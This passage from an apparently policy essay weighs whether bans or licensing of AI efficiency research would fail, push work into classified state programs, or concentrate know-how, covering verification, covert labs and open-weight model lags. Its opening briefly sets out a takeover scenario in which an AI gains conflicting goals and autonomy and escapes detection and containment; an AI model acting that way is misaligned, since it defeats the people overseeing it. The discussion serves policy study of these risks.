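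Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) gives a fuller version. It responds to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Castro replies that nobody has an empirical basis for such a number, because there is no record of similar events and no model for deriving a probability of extinction from today's capabilities. The scenario also requires an AI to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People must then fail to detect or contain it, and it must overcome any remaining physical and institutional obstacles. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but Castro sees little evidence that all of it will occur.

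Castro compares the fear to earlier ones about self-replicating nanomachines and about black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. The collider comparison is weak because physicists could check that fear against the cosmic rays that have always struck the Earth with more energy than the machine produces, and no comparable evidence exists for ASI. Castro is right that the 10% figure is a judgement, but the lack of data is not evidence that the true figure is low. His stronger point is that more capable AI would give researchers better tools for interpretability, cybersecurity and testing safeguards, so holding capability back would also hold back safety work. Persuasion's article extends this argument to dangers outside AI, such as an asteroid strike, that advanced systems might help prevent.

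Castro's alternative, auditing high-risk systems, doesn't solve the problem of efficiency. Auditors can examine a system if they know who is building it. If better algorithms let a small group train one on a few unmonitored chips, auditors wouldn't know whom to audit. This doesn't trouble Castro much, since he doubts that the system would be catastrophic, but people who think it could be can't simply replace a research restriction with his audits.

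### Which critics make which claim

Castro also seems to make both claims. According to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, a loose trade-press account of his article in The Dispatch, he considers a ban unenforceable and likens it to "unilateral disarmament". The disarmament comparison applies only if rivals don't adopt the ban too.

| Critic | Would a restriction fail? | Would it do harm if it held? | Main target |
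|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | Probably, because countries would refuse or cheat | Yes, through the risk of tyranny | A pause on frontier models |
| Matthew Barnett | Eventually, without a very strong global regime | Yes, through a police state and lost benefits | An indefinite pause, including on algorithms |
| Bostrom | It could, in several ways | It could, especially if it were early or permanent | Badly designed or badly timed pauses |
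| Marcus | Yes, if the United States acted alone | Yes, if it were permanent | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Castro of ITIF | Yes | Yes, through lost science and security | A ban on superintelligence, and limits on inquiry |

### National pauses and verified treaties

Supporters of restriction can reply that many of these predictions are about a pause that covers only some countries. If every country able to develop frontier AI joined a treaty and admitted inspectors, reckless researchers would have no laboratory abroad to join, and no outside government could use the pause to get ahead. The MIRI draft aims for such a treaty and also covers chip research, which Belrose expected a realistic pause to leave out.

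Bostrom accepts part of this reply. He thinks a ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid the shift to military work that a national pause with a security exemption would encourage. But other risks would grow, because a mistaken ban would be harder to end if no country could continue development, and the enforcement system might itself become totalitarian. The reply is therefore a much stronger answer to the claim that restrictions would fail than to the claim that they would do harm if they succeeded.

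The critics answer that restrictions are likely to be national or leaky. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly supports this. It would take effect in only one country, though its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would make it American policy to seek an international ban through agreements, work with allies and export controls. In Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), Sanders acknowledges that none of this can happen in the United States alone, and he cites the arms agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev as proof that rivals can make a deal.

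Casar argues that the United States should act first to show China it is serious. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he also says that an American pause would slow China, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. The effect would probably be limited, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already in use, and their own efficiency research would continue. President Trump and Representative Brett Guthrie object that limits on American companies would help China, so even national restrictions face strong opposition.

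Realism about how governments regulate can also be a reason to act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, largely because governments might regulate badly. But they also expect that disruption from AI could provoke a backlash and lead to poorly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. They recommend preparing now, with measures that target only development likely to cause serious and irreversible harm. If automated AI research later crossed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. The website version of Article VIII restricts any improvement in efficiency, so it is too broad to meet their standard. A narrow rule against methods that dramatically reduce training compute might meet it, if officials could identify such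 methods in advance. *Radical Optionality* objects to moratoriums on kinds of AI research on the related ground that a precautionary approach starts from uncertainty about the risks, so it gives officials little guidance on what to regulate.

Whether a treaty would hold depends largely on what governments believe. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that AI capable of wiping out humanity serves no country's interest. A government that agreed would have little reason to build ASI in secret, whatever its rivals did. Belrose's prediction that governments would cheat assumes they would see ASI mainly as a prize.

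Miotti's argument is weaker for efficiency research. A government could be convinced that ASI would kill everyone and still want cheaper training for its translation systems, drones and intelligence analysis. Each gain would be useful immediately, and no single gain would seem to bring catastrophe much closer. The work would also be easier to hide than a large training run, since many useful experiments need only a few chips. A treaty could therefore stop its members from building ASI for some years even as they broke its rules on efficiency research.

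## Whether the work would move into classified state programs

Critics of restriction expect governments to continue efficiency research in secret after banning it for everyone else, because cheaper AI would be useful to a government even if it never built ASI.

States could move the research into classified programs in three ways. A law could exempt defence work, so that military laboratories could legally do research forbidden to universities. A state could hire the researchers, take over their results and continue the work itself. Or it could sign a treaty that bans the research for all members, then secretly break it.

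### Exemptions for defence work

An exemption for defence would move efficiency research into classified programs only if defence agencies chose to do the research themselves instead of buying finished models. Lawmakers do sometimes exempt defence from AI laws. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The draft bill that Miotti describes would also leave room for defence work.

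The MIRI draft has no such exemption. Article VIII binds the states themselves, so it covers an army laboratory as fully as a start-up.

Article VII of the draft, on monitoring chips, allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at facilities that are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues say that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. The coalition would still need to verify that nobody was using those sites for dangerous AI work, and Scher and colleagues admit that countries might see the unequal treatment as unfair. The reduced access would also give a government that wanted to do forbidden research an obvious reason to do it there.

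Some secret research would also be legal under the draft. Article VIII does not require anyone to publish the results of Controlled Research, so a government could confine this research to its own laboratories and hide it from the public, though not from the reviewers.

### States that take over the researchers

To take over the research, a government would have to value it, have enough chips for experiments, and find researchers willing to work for the state. A ban on private research would probably make the researchers easier to recruit. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. They cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's research laboratory for general AI in 2025 and estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of compute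 to develop a frontier model. If a ban ended these people's current work, a government would compete with far fewer employers to hire them, and a team of 150 would cost little relative to a defence budget.

Governments have recruited scientists in this way before. In the last months of the Second World War, Britain and the United States ran the Alsos Mission, which captured German nuclear scientists and tried to keep them from the Soviet Union. Project Overcast, also known as Operation Paperclip, recruited German rocket engineers to work for the United States. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for containing dangerous research, and suggest that states could control AI researchers by paying them well. But the rocket engineers went on to build rockets for the United States, so that precedent supports the critics at least as much as it supports the proposal.

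A better precedent for supporters of restrictions is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A similar program for AI researchers would have to offer work that interested them and didn't make general-purpose models more efficient. Governments would also have to prefer such a program to using the researchers' skills themselves.

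### What is public about classified AI work

The US military already uses frontier models on secret networks, but it mostly gets them from companies. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection agreed to provide AI for classified networks. The agreements concern using AI to combine data and support decisions, so they are not evidence of secret research on algorithms.

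Plans to train models on secret data come closer to research. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, earlier models could read classified data but not learn from it. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained further in an accredited data centre on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

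The military can train an existing model on secret reports without a new algorithm, but doing so gives it much of what a classified research program would need, including secure data centres, cleared engineers and copies of frontier models. It would also complicate inspection, because an inspector who found chips training a model at a military site would have to establish, without seeing the data, that the engineers were using known methods.

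A state can put a lot of pressure on a developer. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, which effectively cut off the company's systems, and that Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Pentagon then turned to other companies rather than seizing Anthropic's models or building replacements in a state laboratory. As long as several companies compete to sell it better models each year, the military has little need to do its own efficiency research. A ban would end that supply of improvements, so the military's current reliance on companies is weak evidence of how it would respond.

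The public also sees only part of this work. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that November that experts had urged the Pentagon to share more about its frontier AI organisation. The office had a new name and a redesigned website, and it had told the public more under its old name.

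Less is public about China. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army published a paper on adapting Meta's freely downloadable Llama models for military intelligence. The paper is evidence of military interest, but published research isn't classified. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that probably no country yet had large, secret, state-run AI facilities, but they expected this to change as governments recognised the strategic importance of artificial superintelligence.

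### How small a hidden laboratory could be

A state has reason to cheat on a treaty only if it expects to gain more from the research than it would lose if caught. It also needs researchers who will keep quiet and chips that inspectors don't know about. The number of chips matters most for detection, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a team of researchers.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that developers could produce about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with eight H100s. The study covers 36 pretraining improvements used in these two models or in the earlier models they were built on. For each one, Barnett read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments, and worked out the speed of the hardware. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a language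 model from 2019, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

The table gives five of the innovations, with hardware speed converted to H100s at the rate the study uses.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
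| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, eight H100s could repeat all the published transformer experiments in under an hour and a half. ZeRO needed very few operations but many chips at once, because its purpose is to coordinate chips. Like ZeRO, a quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and so could be tested without a full training run.

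These figures leave out a lot of work. Papers describe successful experiments but seldom the failures that came before them, and later teams often used far more compute to check that an idea worked in larger models. The study also omits innovations that companies kept secret. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save compute. Barnett thinks people under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps turn to innovations that need less compute.

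The computing requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed across the dataset rose about 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, more than sixty times what the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. A hidden laboratory with only a few chips would then miss much of what a normal one could discover, unless its researchers found ways to experiment with less compute.

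The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* show how far a small laboratory could underestimate a method whose savings grow with scale. The modern transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for 2023, the researchers estimated that switching to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This figure is uncertain because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters.

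The new rule for balancing model size against data would have been even harder to recognise. It performed about as well as the old rule at the model sizes first used to test the old rule, and better only in larger runs. The researchers also say that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a laboratory with eight chips would probably discard them.

These findings are compatible with Barnett's. The transformer took few resources to invent and already had an advantage at small scale, although its largest savings came later. A hidden team could make a similar discovery, but it would have more trouble picking out the only one of ten promising ideas that would keep its advantage in a large model.

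A state with a few thousand chips in a military data centre could run such tests. It might not need them if it only wanted cheaper AI for a particular task, such as translation. Such small gains are therefore the most likely result of cheating, while progress toward ASI would require a cluster that is harder to hide.

### How inspectors would look for hidden research

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research restriction, eight of them aimed mainly at covert projects. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to work best against these projects. To encourage whistleblowers, he suggests large rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for them and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could also watch for unusual hiring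 and AI chip rentals, intercept communications, and talk to people close to known researchers.

His list also includes search warrants, sting operations, interviews with scientists and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would also let states monitor where people who once did restricted research live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Such measures depend on knowing whom to watch, so a country could avoid some of them by training new researchers in secret.

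Scher is less hopeful about finding chips. He knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of about eight H100s in the world, and he regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for verification. Inspectors could still limit what a covert project achieved if they reviewed the code run on large monitored clusters. If a secret laboratory invented a more efficient training method and its government used it on one of those clusters, inspectors would notice the unfamiliar method and discover the project. The government would also need a large hidden cluster to use the method undetected.

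Article X of the MIRI draft would let inspectors request a challenge inspection of a site they suspected. The host country would have 24 hours to admit them, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but according to Scher no country has ever demanded one.

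Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified AI research. Even if no such research existed, other states would need to verify its absence. A country could obey the treaty completely and still appear to be cheating because it was protecting unrelated military secrets. Its rivals might respond by starting programs of their own.

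Barnett's main reason for hope is that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they deeply distrusted each other. He also suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies, and records of chip sales as partial substitutes for entering a sensitive building. These would help find a large data centre, but would be much less useful for finding an office with one rack of chips, where researchers could still produce a valuable algorithm.

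### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program is the clearest case of a state cheating on a ban of this kind. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons and came into force in 1975. Within two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories with a cover story of civilian work on medicines and vaccines. The whole weapons program grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

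Outsiders had grounds for suspicion in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons program that year. The state had kept most of it secret for about 17 years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

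Efficiency research resembles the Soviet program in several ways. Civilian and military scientists use much of the same equipment and knowledge, so a laboratory can have a believable cover. A weapons program can start in a few ordinary-looking buildings. Mistrust also helped sustain the Soviet program, since Alibek and his colleagues were told that the United States had a secret program too. The United States had given up its offensive program in 1969, which illustrates Barnett's point about the need to prove that no secret program exists.

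The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, while the MIRI draft would have them, along with rewards for whistleblowers and controls on chips. Weapons factories also leave physical evidence, such as the spores at Sverdlovsk, that an algorithm does not. The incentive to cheat might also be greater with AI, because a state has little everyday use for anthrax. Belrose made the same point about chemical weapons.

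The Soviet program is also poor evidence that a ban moves research into secret laboratories. The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons program, and it expanded that program while other countries closed theirs. The treaty did not drive a large community of civilian researchers into the military. The Soviet case shows that a state that wants banned weapons may cheat, but it is weak evidence about whether governments would take over civilian AI research.

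### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

Secrecy can also reveal that something is being hidden. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak announced that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working in secret on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one.

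His letter probably wasn't decisive, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on bomb research since 1941. But he had drawn a correct inference from journals in a library. Governments that restricted efficiency research could expect rivals to read AI journals in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs, already analyses published science as part of its inspections, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI.

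An analyst would learn less from missing AI papers than Flerov learned from missing fission papers. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so they have less publishing to stop. If a treaty banned the research everywhere, papers would disappear in every country at once, whether or not any country was cheating. Analysts would learn more from watching researchers. Barnett thinks it could be hard to recruit top researchers into a secret program unnoticed, because there are so few of them.

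A national ban would create the opposite danger of a false alarm. If the United States forbade efficiency research and American papers on it stopped appearing, an analyst in Beijing might conclude, as Flerov did about fission, that the work had become secret. That conclusion could easily be wrong. American physicists began withholding fission papers voluntarily in 1940, before the government started a full-scale bomb project, so an analyst who took their silence that year as proof of such a project would have been mistaken.

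### Whether secret work would cancel the benefit

A ban could greatly reduce total efficiency research even if some of the work moved into classified programs. Critics who treat that movement as proof that a ban would fail confuse the amount of classified research with its share of the total. Suppose researchers now put 100 units of effort a year into open (unclassified) efficiency research and 5 into classified research. If a ban cuts the open effort to 5 and governments triple the classified effort to 15, total effort falls from 105 to 20, while the classified share rises from about 5% to 75%.

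The total amount of research affects how soon a compute cap stops working, while the state's share of it affects who controls new methods and how much of the work outsiders can check. In this example, the ban has cut research by four-fifths and left the state doing most of what remains, so supporters and critics can each point to a real effect.

If progress were proportional to effort, efficiency would grow by about 23% a year instead of tripling, and compute requirements would take just over five years, instead of one, to fall to a third. If progress followed the square root of effort, efficiency would grow by about 61% a year, and the same fall would take 2.3 years. To cancel the cut completely, governments would have to raise classified effort twentyfold, from 5 to 100. If the 100 units represented the 5,000 technical staff at top companies, classified programs would have to grow from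 250 people to 5,000, which rivals would very probably notice.

Scher informally estimates that a ban would leave 1–10% of today's effort, which is lower than the 19% in this example. His estimate could be too high or too low, depending mainly on what governments did. Headcounts can also mislead, because if Luan is right that fewer than 150 people can lead frontier development, a state that recruited most of them would get far more than 3% of the field's ability.

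Some people who want AI research stopped would welcome a move to secret laboratories, because they expect isolated groups to progress slowly. Researchers build on each other's results, so if one small group can't share a discovery, only that group can take the next step, and other groups may waste years repeating its work. Groups that can't publish, sell services or raise money from investors would also struggle to pay for staff and chips.

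This argument is convincing for a few private researchers with a hidden rack of chips, but a state could avoid most of these handicaps. It could pay researchers from the defence budget, give them a military data centre, and let them share results with each other inside the program. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, worked this way, with regular colloquia where scientists discussed problems from across the project. A state could also steal results from other countries' programs, as the Soviet Union did.

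Isolation would still slow a state's progress. Classified programs can now learn from everything that universities and companies publish, and a ban would end most of that publishing. If two rival states divided the 15 units of classified effort equally and shared nothing, each would have only 7.5 units. If progress is proportional to effort, efficiency in each program would improve by about 8% a year, unless spies or leaks gave it access to the other's work.

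AI systems may reduce this disadvantage by doing some of the research. A state that couldn't quietly recruit 500 experts might instead run thousands of copies of a capable model, with no risk of the copies leaking to another country through defection. Scher warns that once AI can automate the research, a covert project will need only compute, so whistleblowers and checks on hiring would become much less useful.

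How far a closed program could get in this way depends on whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it could if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure has been about 9% since developers introduced coding agents. On that estimate, a closed program with fixed resources would get help from its models, but its progress would not keep accelerating.

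The estimate is based on scarce data, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the figure is rising. They also note that a shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress however capable the models became. A private group with eight chips would soon reach that limit, but a state with thousands of unmonitored chips might not, so access to military data centres matters more to a research ban as AI takes over more of the work.

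## Whether know-how would concentrate in licensed companies

A restriction can still allow some efficiency research by people with permission. The MIRI draft would do this through Controlled Research and medium-sized training runs that inspectors could approve. Critics predict that a few established companies would get most of the permissions, and that knowledge of how to make AI cheaper would become concentrated in those companies.

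### How a licence would gather know-how

The concentration of know-how would start with the cost of qualifying for a licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the United States could license frontier AI through "approval regulation". A developer would have to argue that its model was safe before starting to build it, and support the argument with extensive testing. Mark and Scher borrow from three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from early research until after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a licence to operate it, and features that prevent accidents. For AI, those features would include computers cut off from outside networks and protection against theft of the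 model.

Monitoring would add to the cost. Scher lists twelve measures for organisations that have the skills and chips to break a research ban. The measures include full-time on-site auditors, software that tracks what employees do on their work devices, and AI review of all production and research code. Several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, would also regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. The auditors would resemble the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

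A company with thousands of employees could meet these requirements, but a four-person start-up would have too few people to provide five signatories. If secure premises, auditors and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget and half of a $10 million one. A regulator could pay for inspections itself or ask less of small laboratories. But eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, so a regulator worried about safety would have little reason to relax the rules for small laboratories.

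If only licence holders could run the experiments, tacit knowledge would concentrate among them. Engineers learn from practice why a training run has become unstable, or which of several promising ideas deserves a larger test, so a young researcher who wanted to learn these skills would have to work for a licence holder. Licence holders would also publish less if inspectors reviewed the results of Controlled Research before publication, as Scher suggests.

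Outsiders who can't read the results may make mistakes without realising it. Mark and Scher quote an account of how American physicists, early in the Second World War, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. They had no published result to check their own against. Supporters of restriction can fairly count that as a success for secrecy, but a small AI laboratory without a licence could make the same sort of mistake, whether or not its work was dangerous.

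Licence holders would become the regulator's main source of advice. Officials have to know what current methods can do to decide which ones to restrict, and other researchers' knowledge would go out of date. Licence holders could then describe their own methods as routine and a rival's as dangerous.

This last step is less certain than the others. A regulator can hire its own experts, and a strict ban would leave many experts looking for work. American academics might also keep publishing. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research more firmly than commercial research, so a court could strike down limits on a university before limits on a company.

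### Market share, knowledge and influence

A restriction on AI efficiency research could increase the concentration of market share, knowledge or political influence while leaving the other two much as they were. Market share is concentrated when a few companies sell most AI services, knowledge when few people know how to build the models, and political influence when a few companies shape the rules.

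Competition for customers can be strong even when few people know how to train the models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes American firms moving work to Chinese models to save money. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A firm that switches does not learn how DeepSeek trained its model.

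A company can also dominate a market when the know-how is widespread. Thousands of engineers understand how a search engine works, yet one company handles most of the world's searches. AI developers can gain a similar advantage by putting their models into products that people already use, as Google did when it added its chatbot to its search engine and office software. Spreading knowledge of efficient training would do little to reduce that advantage.

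The critics' prediction is mainly about knowledge and influence, so counting the companies that sell AI would be a poor test of it. A government that kept prices low by allowing many resellers would not have answered the objection.

### What a full ban would do to the leading companies

Nobody would receive a licence for Banned Research, so a full ban would apply equally to leading companies and graduate students. Under the agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Scher names as examples, would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could continue to serve their existing models. They would keep their market lead without gaining new knowledge.

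That lead could last a long time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, though it calls the figure speculative. The MIRI draft would limit a newcomer to 10²⁴ FLOP. To match GPT-5 within that limit, the newcomer would need methods 66 times as efficient as OpenAI's. If efficiency tripled each year, such methods would exist a little under four years after GPT-5's release in August 2025. If a ban stopped progress before then, no legal training run would match GPT-5.

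Part of this gap has already closed. Less than six months after GPT-5, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute. Better algorithms may not explain the whole saving, since distillation from a stronger model can also save compute. Kimi K2.5 still took almost six times the compute the draft allows. Under a compute cap, a new company could challenge the models already on sale mainly through further efficiency gains, and a research ban would prevent those gains.

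Models that people can already download would limit the incumbents' power. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, but nobody can recall the copies. A business that disliked OpenAI's prices during a ban could still pay someone to run Kimi K2.5, although developers could add few new models to the available options while the ban lasted.

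During a full ban, the leading companies would lose some of their know-how, because no one could legally practise frontier training and some of the people who knew how to do it would retire or change fields. The companies would still have their code, chips and records of failed experiments, so they would probably be the first to restart when the ban ended. A full ban would therefore tend to preserve the concentration of knowledge that existed when it began, whereas a licensing system would increase it each year.

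A company that earned money from old models and faced no new competitors might lobby to extend the ban. But the ban would also remove the prospect of better products, which is much of what the company's investors are paying for, so it might lobby just as hard for an exemption.

### Whether efficiency gains help outsiders

The objection to licensing assumes that outsiders benefit from efficiency research today. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows that outsiders do benefit, but so do the largest developers.

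In their model, cheaper chips and better algorithms both increase the performance that a given investment buys. More people can therefore afford a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. Developers also get better performance from the same budget, including the developer that already spends the most, which is called the performance effect.

The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Running a model also becomes cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

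The performance effect keeps the largest developers ahead. If everyone adopts a method that makes training three times as efficient, a start-up with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, and a leading company with 10²⁶ can do what used to take 3 × 10²⁶. The company still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the start-up. If efficiency kept improving for both, then by the time the start-up could do what used to take 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could do what used to take 10²⁸.

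Efficiency gains spread old capabilities without closing the gap at the frontier. Outsiders catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a larger budget adds almost nothing. But in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, a small lead can be worth a great deal, and Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep dominating.

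Leading companies have also widened the gap by spending more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. Under the MIRI cap, a company that could afford 10²⁶ operations would be limited to 10²⁴, the same as any approved competitor able to pay for that much. Better methods would then be one of the main advantages left, and a competitor could not make up for a secret threefold efficiency gain by buying more chips.

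A licensed company training at 10²⁴ would start with a hundred times the compute of a university laboratory training at 10²², the most anyone could use without approval. If the company improved its methods threefold a year and shared none of them, its advantage in effective compute would be 2,700-fold after three years. If monitoring and a smaller workforce slowed the gain to 41% a year, the advantage would be about 280-fold. If the company shared its methods, the advantage would stay at a hundredfold, whatever the rate of progress.

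### How knowledge leaves companies now

Companies already withhold much of what they know. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost no such information. Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to competition and fears of misuse, and add that developers have become reluctant to disclose even how much compute they used. Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes training compute estimates for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The missing estimates are only a rough sign of secrecy, since some of the newest open-weight models lack them too.

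A fair comparison therefore sets a licensing system against today's corporate secrecy rather than open science. If a leading company would have kept a method secret anyway, a rule against publishing it makes no difference to outsiders.

Even so, outsiders have stayed close behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open models behind the best closed ones at about three months in October 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis put it at four months, or 8 points on its index, for the period since January 2026. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

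In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind.

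These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and those companies may run them badly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a successor to K2.5, set a record for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the best American models.

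On nearly all of these measures, outsiders are less than a year behind, although the leading companies publish little. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that methods spread mainly through employees who changed jobs, but also through leaks and independent discovery by other teams.

A licensing requirement could close each of these routes. An engineer who left a licensed company could legally use what she knew only at another licensed company. An unlicensed team that discovered a method independently would be breaking the law, or would at least have to report the discovery to a regulator. Auditors and monitoring software would make leaks riskier. A legal restriction could therefore concentrate knowledge much more than corporate secrecy has, because secrecy does little to stop outsiders from having the same idea.

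Other developers could probably still use distillation for as long as companies sold access to their models. This method copies abilities more readily than understanding, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the harder cyber tasks. The lag in months can therefore understate how far behind outsiders are in know-how.

The degree of concentration also depends on which countries take part. Chinese developers now provide many of the leading open-weight models, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A purely American licensing system would concentrate American know-how in a few companies, but those companies would still compete with Chinese laboratories, which would continue to publish models. A treaty that included China would remove that competition.

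### Secret patents in the Second World War

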